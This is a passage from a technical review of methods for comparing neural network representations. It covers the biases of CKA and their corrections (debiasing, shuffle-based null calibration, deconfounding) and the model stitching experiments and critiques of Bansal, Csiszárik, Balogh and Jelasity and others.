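The method worked for arbitrary targets. Davari and colleagues gave one network's CKA heatmap the outline of a Christmas tree and another's the outline of a carrot, and accuracy never fell below 85.3%. They also took ResNets of two, four and five times the standard width and made their heatmaps almost identical to that of the standard network. This removed the block structure from the heatmaps, while accuracy went from about 93.8% to between 93.2% and 94.1%.

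The training goal didn't specify how to change the scores. A plot of the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had all become similar showed that training had moved part of one class away from everything else. This is the same kind of shift that the theorem describes.

These experiments show that a network's CKA scores do not determine how well it does its task. They are weaker evidence about networks that nobody has tampered with, because ordinary training doesn't reward a particular heatmap. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of the problematic transformations may not arise in many applications, and they advise particular caution with downloaded models whose training is unknown. However, the dominant images of the block structure arose in ordinary training, and they distort the score in much the same way. Accuracy is also a coarse test of behaviour, because two equally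 accurate networks can make errors on different images.

Comparing the order of distances instead of their sizes can limit the influence of extreme inputs. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, take three inputs A, B and C and check whether two networks agree on which of B and C is closer to A. Their triplet similarity index is the share of all triplets on which the networks agree. Moving an input can affect only the triplets that include it, so moving 1% of 10,000 inputs can change the index by at most 0.03, however far they move. The guarantee is much weaker against shifts like the cube's, since moving half the inputs leaves only about one triplet in eight untouched.

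Another advantage of the index is that its null baseline doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the width, whereas CKA's does. The baseline is 0.5 because two unrelated representations agree on half of their triplets by chance (ignoring ties).

### Unrelated wide layers get high scores

CKA's null baseline is its score for two unrelated tables, X and Y, each with *n* rows and *d* columns of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. This score is not 0.

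The numerator of CKA, ‖YᵀX‖², is the sum of *d*² squared dot products between columns of Y and columns of X. Each dot product is zero on average, but its square is about *n* on average, so the numerator comes to about *d*²*n*. The denominator contains ‖XᵀX‖. The *d* diagonal entries of XᵀX are the dot products of columns with themselves, which are about *n* each, so their squares add up to *dn*². The other entries, of which there are nearly *d*², behave like those in the numerator and add about *d*²*n*. The total is *dn*(*n* + *d*), and the same holds for Y. Therefore

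CKA ≈ *d*²*n* / (*dn*(*n* + *d*)) = *d*/(*n* + *d*) = *r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* = *d*/*n*.

| Units per input (*r*) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null baseline of CKA | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

For layers of different widths, the baseline is the geometric mean of the two layers' values of *r*/(1 + *r*). A convolutional layer with 64 channels on an 8 by 8 grid has 4,096 activations per image, so with 10,000 images *r* is 0.41 and the baseline is 0.29.

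Real activations are less varied than random numbers, because many units carry overlapping information. The baseline, which is the average score over every possible shuffling of one table's rows, is exactly √(D₁D₂)/(*n* − 1), where D₁ and D₂ are the two layers' effective dimensions on those inputs. A very wide layer with one dominant direction therefore has a low baseline, and *r*/(1 + *r*) describes the case in which every unit varies independently. In the four-input example both effective dimensions are 2, so two unrelated networks with the same geometry would score 2/3 on average, which is higher than the networks' actual score of 0.5.

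CKA can also be inflated when networks do have something in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, considers two representations whose corresponding units have a correlation of 0.5 and are otherwise independent. With unlimited inputs, their CKA would be 0.25, but with a fixed number of inputs it approaches 1 as the layers get wider. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between networks trained from different seeds approaches 1 as the networks get wider. Some of a rise like that may come from width alone, rather than greater similarity, unless researchers correct for it.

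The correction targets the diagonals of the Gram matrices K and L, where the chance agreement arises. Each diagonal entry is an input's dot product with itself, which is positive for any network. For the random tables these entries are about *d*, so the *n* diagonal positions contribute about *nd*² to the numerator, ⟨K, L⟩. Off-diagonal entries are as often positive as negative, so their products cancel on average and the diagonal accounts for the whole numerator.

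Debiased CKA therefore sets the diagonals of K and L to zero and centers the other entries with slightly different divisors. It subtracts the row sum and the column sum, each divided by *n* − 2, from each off-diagonal entry, and then adds the sum of the whole table divided by (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2). The score is again the cosine between the two tables. It can be negative, and for unrelated representations it is about 0 on average. For the four-input example it is −0.5, which is correctly below chance.

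*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared ordinary and debiased CKA by pairing a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables of between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns (the formula gives 0.07 for 10 columns and 0.71 for 250,000), while debiased CKA stayed near 0.

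They also compared image classifiers with brain recordings, where inputs are scarce. Three people had viewed 720 images in a scanner, and some brain regions had more than 700 measuring points. When the researchers shuffled the brain data, so that the network's activations for each image were paired with the brain's response to a different image, ordinary CKA hardly fell. Debiased CKA was 0 for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly paired data. Only the debiased scores reproduced the pattern from previous work, in which early visual areas resemble a classifier's early layers and later areas resemble its later layers.

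Kornblith and colleagues had already described the debiased estimator in an updated version of their 2019 paper, but Murphy and colleagues note that researchers still publish ordinary CKA scores. The block-structure studies did use the unbiased estimator for the sums inside CKA. They needed it because they saved memory by computing these sums on batches of 256 images and averaging them. With batches that small, ordinary CKA would give two unrelated layers of 4,096 independent units a score of 0.94.

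More inputs also reduce the problem. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) computed CKA between many pairs of vision models, using 1 to 40 images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Scores from most versions of CKA stabilised at 10,000 images. RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance needed 30,000, probably because a score based on close neighbours depends more on which images are sampled.

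### Picking the best of many layer pairs

When two networks differ in depth or design, it is usually unclear which layers correspond. Researchers often compute CKA for every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. Even if all the scores were due to chance, the highest would be well above the average, and the gap would grow with the number of pairs. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 2,304 about 3.5.

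Scores of neighbouring layers are correlated, which weakens the inflation from comparing many layer pairs. Gröger and colleagues prove an upper limit on this inflation that holds even when the scores are not independent, and that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. Deeper networks also tend to be wider, so their scores are usually inflated by both width and the number of layer pairs.

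Their remedy, null calibration, estimates the chance level from the activations themselves:

1. Compute the score *s* for the two activation matrices.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that its activations no longer belong to the same inputs as those beside them, and compute the score again. Do this 200 times or more.
3. Sort the real score together with the shuffled ones. The threshold τ is the value that about 5% of them exceed. With 200 shuffles, it is the 191st of the 201 scores, counting from the lowest.
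4. Report (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if *s* is below τ.

If the threshold is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, and a perfect score remains 1. Shuffling breaks the link between the two networks but doesn't change the width of each layer, its dominant directions or its extreme inputs, so the threshold fits those activations and doesn't come from a formula for random numbers. In the four-input example, 8 of the 24 possible shuffles give a score of 1 and the other 16 give 0.5. The 5% threshold would therefore be 1, and even two identical networks couldn't exceed it, because four inputs are too few to rule out chance.

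If the reported score is a maximum over layer pairs, the shuffled scores must be maxima too. For each shuffle, the researcher applies one new input order to every layer of one network, which keeps the correlations between layers, then computes all the pairs and records only the highest score. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best is not enough. With a 5% threshold, about seven of 144 unrelated pairs would pass by chance, and the maximum would come from one of those.

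Gröger and colleagues first tested the calibration method on random data with no shared structure, using 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units. They drew the data from the normal distribution and from distributions with more extreme values. Raw CKA rose with the ratio of units to inputs, while the calibrated scores stayed at 0. No more than the intended 5% of unrelated pairs passed the threshold. When the researchers added a shared signal, the method detected it more often as the signal grew stronger, so the low false alarm rate was not the result of rejecting every pair.

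One test of the effect of depth used pairs of artificial networks with 2 to 128 layers, where every layer was independent random noise with eight units per input. The highest raw score between any two layers was larger for 128-layer networks than for 2-layer networks. Calibrating each pair of layers separately removed only part of the increase, while calibrating the maximum removed it.

These tests used artificial data, but a further check used two families of pretrained vision transformers. The models in each family differ in width but share a training method and data. On 1,024 images, the threshold rose with the combined width of the two models being compared, with a correlation of 0.88. The baseline therefore depends on width in real networks too, even though their units are far from independent.

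For linear CKA, the calibrated scores closely matched the debiased ones, so the choice between them matters little for a single pair of layers. But shuffling also works for maxima and for any measure, including those for which nobody has derived a correction. It takes little compute for CKA because reordering the inputs only rearranges the Gram matrix. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles added about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers. Gröger and colleagues developed the method to recheck reports that vision and language models grow more alike as they get larger.

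Shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, which is false when they come in groups. For example, if each row of the table is one position in an image, rows from the same image resemble each other. Shuffling rows individually breaks up these groups and can set the threshold too low, so the researcher has to shuffle whole images or otherwise keep the groups intact.

### Inputs that resemble each other in any network

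Debiasing and shuffling remove chance agreement. Two networks can also agree because both preserve similarities already present in the inputs. Two photographs of white boats on blue water have similar pixels, so the early layers of almost any network will give them similar activations, even if the network has learned nothing.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues showed the effect with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They made two random networks by adding different large random noise to all its weights. For comparison, they used the original network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, whose early layers should be similar to the original's. They recorded each network's first-layer activations on 20 CIFAR-10 images.

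| Pair of networks | CKA | Deconfounded CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Two random networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Original and further-trained network | 0.95 | 0.72 |

By ordinary CKA, the random networks were more alike than the trained ones. Deconfounded CKA reverses the order. It starts with a third table, K₀, of the similarities between the raw inputs. It subtracts from K the multiple of K₀ that best fits it, then does the same for L. The remainders may no longer be valid tables of dot products, so the method discards their negative eigenvalues and rescales what is left before computing CKA as usual. The result is still invariant to rotation and uniform scaling.

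Width must also have raised these scores, because Cui and colleagues used the ordinary CKA estimator on only 20 images. With that estimator and that many inputs, two unrelated layers of just 64 independent units would score about 0.76.

Their larger experiment is more convincing. They compared 50 pairs of random ResNets with 50 pairs of trained ones, using the CIFAR-10 test images for both. In each trained pair, one network was trained on ImageNet and the other on CIFAR-10. For each of the network's eight blocks, they counted how many trained pairs scored clearly above the random pairs. Averaged over the blocks, 24% of the trained pairs did so with ordinary CKA and 50% with deconfounded CKA. In the third and fourth blocks, every trained pair did so with deconfounded CKA and none with ordinary CKA.

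Davari and colleagues found a similar result without the correction. They compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with an untrained one and with one that could only memorize its training images because their labels were randomly assigned. Corresponding early layers of the three networks had high CKA scores with one another, yet their filters looked completely different and their features were not equally useful for classification. Kornblith and colleagues, however, had found that trained networks were dissimilar to untrained ones, so untrained networks do not always score as similar to trained ones.

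Shuffling would not lower such scores to 0, because both networks respond in related ways to the same photographs. Gröger and colleagues found calibrated scores of 0 for unrelated random networks given identical inputs, but those inputs were random vectors, which have no clusters of similar inputs for the networks to preserve.

A score of 0.99 for two random networks correctly describes their geometry, since both preserve the layout of the pixels, but it is misleading as evidence that they have learned the same thing. Deconfounded CKA measures whether two networks have changed the similarities between inputs in the same way, which is closer to what the convergence claim is about. It subtracts the influence of the inputs, assuming that this influence is linear and additive. Cui and colleagues tested this assumption by adding nonlinear terms, which did not improve the fit.

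In the last four blocks, neither version of CKA distinguished the trained pairs from the random ones. Cui and colleagues suggest that the trained networks really differ there, because later layers represent object classes, and ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different ones.

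## How model stitching works and what it first showed

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Even a corrected CKA score leaves this open, because it describes only the geometry of the two sets of activations. In stitching, a small trainable map connects the early layers of one network, the sender, to the later layers of another, the receiver. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the method. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) and independent work by Csiszárik and colleagues developed it into a general way of comparing networks.

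### The procedure and the penalty

1. Take two trained networks and freeze all their weights.
2. Choose a layer in each. Keep the sender's layers up to that point and the receiver's layers after it.
3. Join the two parts with a stitching layer, a simple map from the sender's activations to vectors of the width that the receiver expects.
4. Train only the stitching layer.
5. On test data, compare the hybrid with the intact receiver.

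Write F₁ for the sender's early part, G for the whole receiver and G₂ for the receiver's later part. S is the stitching family, the set of maps that the researcher allows, and L is the loss. The stitching penalty is

penalty = min L(G₂ ∘ s ∘ F₁) − L(G), with the minimum over all s in S,

where G₂ ∘ s ∘ F₁ means applying F₁ first, then s, then G₂.

In the two-unit example from the first section, suppose the receiver is the original network, with activations (3, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 1) on the three inputs, and the sender is the rotated one, with activations (−1, 3), (−2, 0) and (−1, 1). The map that sends (x, y) to (y, −x) turns each of the sender's vectors into the receiver's vector for the same input. The receiver's next layer then outputs 5, −2 and 1 as before, so the penalty is 0.

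For convolutional networks, the usual stitching layer is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map to the channels at every grid position. Between two layers with 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, it has 4,160 parameters (64 × 64 weights and 64 constants), while an unrestricted linear map would have nearly 17 million. For transformers, the stitching layer applies the same affine map to every token's vector (for images, every patch's). If the two grids differ in size, *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) resizes the sender's grid by interpolation before applying the map.

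The penalty has the units of the loss. If L is the error rate on CIFAR-10, a penalty of 3 points means that replacing the receiver's early layers with the sender's lowers accuracy by 3 points. Bansal and colleagues contrast this with CKA, where the difference between a score of 0.9 and one of 0.8 is hard to interpret. The penalty can also be negative, which means that the hybrid has a lower loss than the receiver. Some researchers instead report relative accuracy, the hybrid's accuracy divided by the receiver's.

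Unlike CKA, stitching is asymmetric. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* explains why. Within a single network, the layers between an earlier layer and a later one always provide a map from the first to the second. A map back may not exist, because the later layer has discarded information. The paper proves that when the loss is cross-entropy (the standard loss for classifiers), a positive penalty equals the extra information about the labels that the receiver's own activations provide beyond the sender's, counting only information that the receiver's later layers and the allowed stitching layers can use. A successful stitch therefore shows that the sender has the information the receiver needs, but stitching in the other direction may still fail.

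The same paper tested how often the direction of stitching matters, using 58 trained image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. The difference in relative accuracy between the two directions was most often near zero, but it was large for many pairs. The paper recommends stitching both ways and reporting the lower result.

### Choosing the stitching family

The stitching family determines which differences affect the penalty. If the family consists of all reorderings of the units, reordering the sender's units doesn't change the penalty, but rotating its activations can raise it. If the family contains all affine maps, as it usually does, no invertible affine change to the sender's activations affects the penalty. CCA has a similar invariance, which makes it useless when units outnumber inputs. Stitching is less prone to that problem because a 1×1 convolution has few weights and the penalty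 is measured on test images not used to fit it.

Stitching with a 1×1 convolution is also stricter than CKA in one respect. Shuffling the positions of a convolutional layer's grid doesn't change CKA computed with one row per image, because CKA ignores rotations and reorderings of the activations in each row. But the shuffle destroys the spatial layout that the next convolution depends on, and a 1×1 convolution can't restore it because it only mixes channels within a position. Bansal and colleagues consider this an advantage of stitching.

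*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* reports a stitching experiment with a much narrower family of maps, which only reorder the channels and multiply each by a positive number. A ReLU network can compensate for these changes in its own weights, and if two networks differed only in these ways, such a map could stitch them perfectly. The researchers tried this on 32 pairs of small convolutional networks that differed in random seed and classified about 91% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The stitched networks came within 10 percentage points of the originals' accuracy at all but one of the layers tested, and with arbitrary affine maps they nearly matched the originals. Reordering and rescaling therefore account for a good part of the difference between seeds, but the remaining gap shows that trained units do not correspond one to one.

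Widening the networks doesn't close that gap. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, paired the units of two ResNets to match their activations as closely as possible, and found that the match stayed nearly constant as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. Except in the narrowest networks, two untrained ResNets matched better than two trained ones.

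The family of stitching layers can also be too flexible. A layer with enough capacity could solve the task itself, using the sender's activations as a scrambled copy of the image, so almost any sender would pass. Bansal and colleagues therefore choose a family that gives the hybrid the same architecture as the receiver. A 1×1 convolution meets this condition because it can merge with the convolution next to it. For two ResNet-18s trained from different seeds, they found that widening the stitching filters from 1×1 to as much as 9×9 hardly affected the error.

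As a control, they also stitched a randomly initialised, untrained network to a trained receiver, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The penalty was high when they cut the networks at a late layer, so the stitching layer was not learning the task by itself. At early layers the penalty was low, and CKA also showed that the first layers of the trained network were similar to those of the random one. A low penalty at an early layer is therefore poor evidence that two networks have learned the same features, since random features would do nearly as well.

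Stitching lies between simpler and more permissive ways of testing a set of features:

| Method | What the researcher trains | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Direct plugging in | nothing | fails if the networks merely order their units differently |
| Linear probe | a new linear classifier on the layer, with no receiver | underrates early layers, where a linear classifier can't yet separate the classes |
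| Stitching | one small map | depends on the family and on how the researcher fits the map |
| Full fine-tuning | all the later layers | can succeed whatever the quality of the early layers |

Lenc and Vedaldi joined networks directly on ImageNet, with no map between them, and the hybrids got more than 99% of images wrong. Direct joining can work better if the networks share a starting point. When Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks with identical, frozen first two blocks, joining the later layers directly reduced accuracy much less. At the other extreme, Bansal and colleagues froze the early layers of an untrained 164-layer ResNet and trained all the layers above them. With that much training, the test could fail to distinguish the untrained layers from trained ones.

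A probe measures how well the classes can be predicted from a layer's activations, but not whether another network could use those activations. An early layer of an excellent network would also generally score lower on a probe than a late layer of a mediocre one.

### Three ways to fit the layer

Researchers fit the stitching layer in three main ways. Two are forms of task loss matching, which trains the layer by gradient descent to improve the hybrid's final output.

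- With true labels, the goal is for the hybrid to classify the training images correctly.
- With the receiver's outputs as targets, the goal is for the hybrid to give each class the same probability as the intact receiver does, including where the receiver is wrong.
- In direct matching, the goal is for the stitching layer's output to reproduce the receiver's own activations at the cut. This uses neither labels nor the receiver's later layers.

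Csiszárik and colleagues tried both kinds of target for task loss matching and found that their results were highly correlated. Direct matching differs much more from either version. Let A and B be the activation matrices of the sender and receiver, with one row per position of each image and a column of ones added to A to allow a constant shift. Direct matching finds the matrix M that minimises ‖AM − B‖, the square root of the summed squared errors. This is ordinary least squares, with the exact solution M = A⁺B, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. If M must be a rotation, the exact solution is M = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of AᵀB.

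In the two-unit example, the receiver's next layer computes twice the first activation minus the second, so adding (10, 20) to every activation vector leaves its output unchanged. A stitching layer that makes this addition is perfect when judged by task loss matching but poor when judged by direct matching, with a squared error of 500 on every input.

Lenc and Vedaldi found a similar divergence in trained networks. They turned images upside down and fitted maps to undo the effect on a network's activations. From the third convolutional layer onwards, maps fitted to the activations reproduced them more accurately than maps fitted to the classification loss, but gave far more errors.

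Csiszárik and colleagues compared task loss matching with direct matching for stitches between networks trained from different random seeds. Task loss matching nearly restored the receiver's accuracy at most layers of a 20-layer ResNet. Its lowest relative accuracy was 80%, just after the first convolution. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers, but its accuracy collapsed at several others.

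They then limited the map to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, and task loss matching again did better than least squares. Least squares uses these dimensions for the directions that explain most of the receiver's variance, so the result indicates that those directions are not always the ones that matter for the receiver's performance. CKA also gives most weight to high-variance directions, so this is a reason to doubt that a high CKA score implies a good stitch.

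Training the layer by gradient descent can end in a poor solution. Csiszárik and colleagues fitted the same stitches from 50 random starting points and 50 least-squares ones. Most runs reached similar accuracy, but some of the random starts got stuck in poor solutions, while the least-squares starts did consistently well. The accuracy of a stitched network is therefore only a lower bound on the best accuracy the allowed family of layers can reach, and a high penalty may reflect a badly fitted layer. Researchers often compute the least-squares solution first and then train from there on the task loss.

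### The first experiments

Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers, as the receiver. They trained it on ImageNet, where it got 43% of test images wrong. The three senders had a similar but not identical design. One was trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of scene photographs), and one on both. The table gives the hybrids' error on ImageNet after the stitching layer was trained on ImageNet labels.

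| Cut after convolutional layer | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on both | Sender trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The penalty grows with depth, and fastest for the sender that was not trained on ImageNet. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers are generic and the fifth is specialised for its task. Even the worst hybrid did far better than chance, which would give a 99.9% error. Given the later control with an untrained sender, though, being able to swap the first layer reveals little about what it learned in training.

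Csiszárik and colleagues extended the test to networks trained on different data sets and to a deeper convolutional network, Inception V1. The task was to predict 40 yes-or-no attributes of celebrity photographs from the CelebA data set. When both networks were trained on CelebA from different seeds, task loss matching gave a relative accuracy of at least 99.8% at every layer. When the sender was trained on ImageNet instead, relative accuracy fell from 99.8% at the earliest cut to 97.0% at the latest.

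Those figures are less impressive than they look, because always guessing the more common answer for each attribute already gives 87.6% relative accuracy. At the latest cut, the hybrid kept about three quarters of the receiver's advantage over this guessing strategy. The researchers warn about this baseline. They also found that stitches between ResNets already had high relative accuracy at the standard width and improved as the networks became wider.

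Bansal and colleagues covered the widest range of conditions. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds: ResNet-18s of three widths, a 164-layer ResNet, a plain five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer (trained on millions of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10's). When they stitched each pair at successive depths, the combined networks made at most 3% more errors than the receiver. The result also held for networks trained on separate sets of images.

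The next comparison was between networks trained with labels and networks trained without them. In self-supervised learning, a network trains on unlabelled images, for example by learning to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same picture. A simple classifier on top then learns the labels. Bansal and colleagues stitched ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet by three such methods (SimCLR, SwAV and DINO) into one trained with labels, with a penalty of at most 5%.

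Labels seemed to matter mainly for the later layers. Networks trained only to tell animals from objects, or trained with 10% or 50% of their labels replaced by random ones, could still supply the first half of a normal CIFAR-10 network with almost no loss of accuracy, but a network trained on entirely random labels could not.

In the last set of experiments, some hybrids did better than the receiver alone. A receiver trained on 10,000 images improved when it received activations from a sender trained on 25,000. A sender trained on 5,000 images did as well as the others when stitched at the first few layers, but much worse at the middle layers. Longer training and greater width had a similar effect. Features from a wide network improved a narrow one, but not the reverse.

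The result could have been different, because the better network could have learned features that the weaker one could not use. In a practical application, Bansal and colleagues trained about half the layers of a network on 5,000 images, froze those layers, and trained the rest on the full data set. The network came within about 3 percentage points of its usual accuracy.

### The Anna Karenina reading

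Bansal and colleagues compare their results with two extreme pictures of training. In the "snowflakes" picture, every network learns its own internal features, which are incompatible with those of any other network. In the "Anna Karenina" picture, named after the novel whose first line is about happy families all being alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same features, and better networks learn better versions of them. If the second picture is right, successful networks should be able to exchange parts with little loss in performance, and parts from a better network should improve a worse one. The experiments support both predictions.

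They state the result for seeds as a conjecture. Replacing the first layer of one network with the first layer of another of the same architecture, then the first two layers, and so on, with a stitching layer each time, gives a sequence of hybrids that leads from one network to the other. If every hybrid has a low test loss, the two networks are "stitching-connected". The conjecture is that for natural architectures and data, almost any two networks trained by gradient descent from independent seeds and on independent samples are stitching-connected. This would be a property of training, because large networks have a vast number of weight settings that fit the training data, and nothing guarantees that the internal features of any two are compatible.

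The Anna Karenina picture is broader than the experiments. It predicts that different architectures will learn similar representations, but the networks in each pair had the same architecture, apart from width in some cases. Bansal and colleagues note that stitching different architectures is tricky and requires a careful choice of the family of stitching layers. All the networks were also image classifiers, and a successful stitch shows only that two representations agree on what the receiving network's task requires.

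The difficulty of that task matters too. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. With the same networks and activations, pairs of layers nearly always looked more similar when the task was to predict the group than when it was to predict the class. A low penalty on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 is therefore a weaker sign of agreement than an equally low one on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

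### The case against CKA

Bansal and colleagues argue that stitching reveals agreement that CKA misses. Their main example is a pair of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, one with SimCLR and one with labels. CKA between them ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers. The stitching penalty never exceeded 3% in either direction, about the same as the penalty between two networks trained with labels from different seeds. They conclude that the two networks differ mostly in directions that don't matter for classification.

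Adding 1,000 units of random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with the original layer but leaves the stitching penalty unchanged, because the stitching layer can give those units zero weight. If the original layer has 100 uncorrelated units with the same variance as the noise, and there are far more inputs than units, CKA between the two versions is 10/√1,100, or about 0.30.

They also object that CKA can show that two networks differ but not that one is better. CKA between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images fell as low as 0 at some layers, while stitching in features learned from more images improved the performance of a network trained on fewer.

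These examples show that two layers can be stitched well despite a low CKA score. The score may still be accurate, since the geometry of the two layers may really differ. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* likewise found, across its thousands of pairs, that stitching nearly always worked when one layer's activations could be reconstructed almost perfectly from the other's, but also often worked when the reconstruction was poor.

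Csiszárik and colleagues deliberately produced a mismatch between CKA and accuracy. They stitched a ResNet to itself with a layer that initially left the activations unchanged, then trained that layer to lower CKA while keeping the task loss low. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy, whereas ordinary stitches between ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92.

They also saw a milder version of this during ordinary task loss matching, when the hybrid's loss fell while the stitching layer's output became less like the receiver's own activations, both by CKA and by least-squares fit. Balogh and Jelasity later found that task loss matching can succeed even between layers with very different functions.

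## Why a successful stitch does not show shared information

Bansal and colleagues treated a low stitching penalty as a sign that two networks had learned similar features. But they stitched only layers at the same depth of the same architecture, where most researchers would expect the features to match. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, stitched layers at every combination of depths, and many pairs whose features should not have matched also stitched successfully.

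Researchers trained 16 small ResNets, with 10 to 18 layers, to more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs of networks, joining every block of the sender to every block of the receiver. The stitching layer resized the sender's grid where needed to match the receiver's. A sender layer could replace almost any receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, although the researchers had expected it to fit only one or two at a similar depth. For example, a layer halfway through the sender could replace any layer in the first half of the receiver, and the hybrid's accuracy stayed near 90%. Stitching an early sender layer into a late receiver layer did not work. The pattern was the same between a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34, and stitches involving untrained networks mostly failed.

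Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. A late layer may contain all the information about the class that the receiver needs, even if the receiver normally takes its input from a different depth. Or the stitching layer may be "hacking" the receiver, producing activations that differ from the receiver's own but still lead to the right answer. They tested the second idea by training another set of stitching layers to reproduce the receiver's activations. The layers trained on the task usually produced activations further from the receiver's own than this second set did, but the difference was too small to settle the question.

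### Stitching a layer to itself

Balogh and Jelasity followed up on the hacking idea with two checks that any similarity measure should pass. Within one network, each layer should be most similar to itself. Between two networks that differ only in random seed, each layer should be most similar to the corresponding layer of the other, as in Kornblith and colleagues' test of CKA.

They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and compared the outputs of the 8 blocks in each ResNet and the 12 in each transformer. They first fitted each stitching layer by direct matching on 100 images, then trained it on the task loss for 30 passes through the training data. They scored each stitch by its relative accuracy. The table shows how often each measure chose the right layer.

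| Measure | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Other seed, ResNet-18 | Other seed, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 100% | 100% | 12.50% | 8.33% |
| Task loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
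| Random guess | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Task loss matching often rated some other layer as more similar to a given layer than the layer itself. Most measures cannot make this mistake. For example, CKA between a layer and itself is 1, the maximum, and direct matching can reproduce a layer from itself with no error. Relative accuracy has no such maximum, because a stitching layer can make the hybrid slightly more accurate than the intact network. When many stitches have nearly the same accuracy as the receiver, small differences decide which one ranks first. Some of the errors in the table may be near-ties of this kind, but even then, task loss matching gives almost the same score to layers that do different jobs.

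Task loss matching starts from the direct matching solution, which passes the check within a network, so training on the task loss must cause the failure. Balogh and Jelasity also found high scores between distant layers in a transformer trained on ImageNet, after only five passes through the data.

### Activations the receiver never produces

One explanation is that training the stitching layer on the task loss leads to out-of-distribution activations. The loss depends only on the stitched network's final output, so nothing keeps the stitching layer's output close to the activations that the receiver's own early layers produce.

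To test this, they built a detector for each layer of the receiver. The detector is a separate classifier that takes the layer's activations as input and gives a score *s* to each of the ten classes. These scores determine a quantity called the energy:

energy = −log(exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*₁₀))

The energy is about −30 if one class scores 30 and the others 0, and about −2.3 if all ten score 0. A low energy therefore means that the detector gives at least one class a high score.

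The researchers trained each detector to classify the receiver's activations for ordinary images. They then trained it further on activations from two sets of images, one resembling CIFAR-10's and the other a collection of 300,000 random images. This second stage penalised energies above −25 for the first set and below −7 for the second. After training, they measured how well the energy separated the stitching layer's output from the receiver's own activations. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

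For task loss matching, the separation was close to 1 for most pairs of layers, even though the hybrids were accurate. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to the corresponding layer of another network. In the transformers and the later layers of the ResNets, even stitching a layer to itself could produce out-of-distribution activations. The stitching layer had started as the identity map, which reproduces the right activations exactly, so training moved it away from a perfect match. Differences in grid size did not cause this, because it also happened in a ResNet whose layers all had the same grid size.

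By contrast, when direct matching gave an accurate hybrid, the detector could hardly distinguish the stitching layer's output from the receiver's own activations, and when the output was out of distribution, accuracy was low. Direct matching can't exploit how the receiver's later layers respond to unusual activations, because it doesn't use those layers.

Out-of-distribution activations alone don't prove a bad match. In the two-unit example, a detector could flag the shift by (10, 20) even though it doesn't change the receiver's output. The evidence against task loss matching is stronger because the unusual activations occur together with failures on the layer checks. Direct matching has weaknesses too, since its accuracy between transformers from different seeds was little better than guessing.

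Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching as the better basis for a similarity score, and it also did well in their rank-correlation tests. Their experiments involved about 40,000 stitching layers, but all the models were image classifiers, and they don't know how the problem depends on task difficulty or model size.

### Networks that use different information

Even if the stitching layer's output resembles the receiver's usual activations, the two networks may have used different features of the input. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, give the example of one network that recognises birds by their song and another by their appearance. They would not call the two representations similar, even if both networks named every bird correctly. Hernandez and colleagues had taken the opposite view, that representations serving similar purposes must in some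 sense encode similar information.

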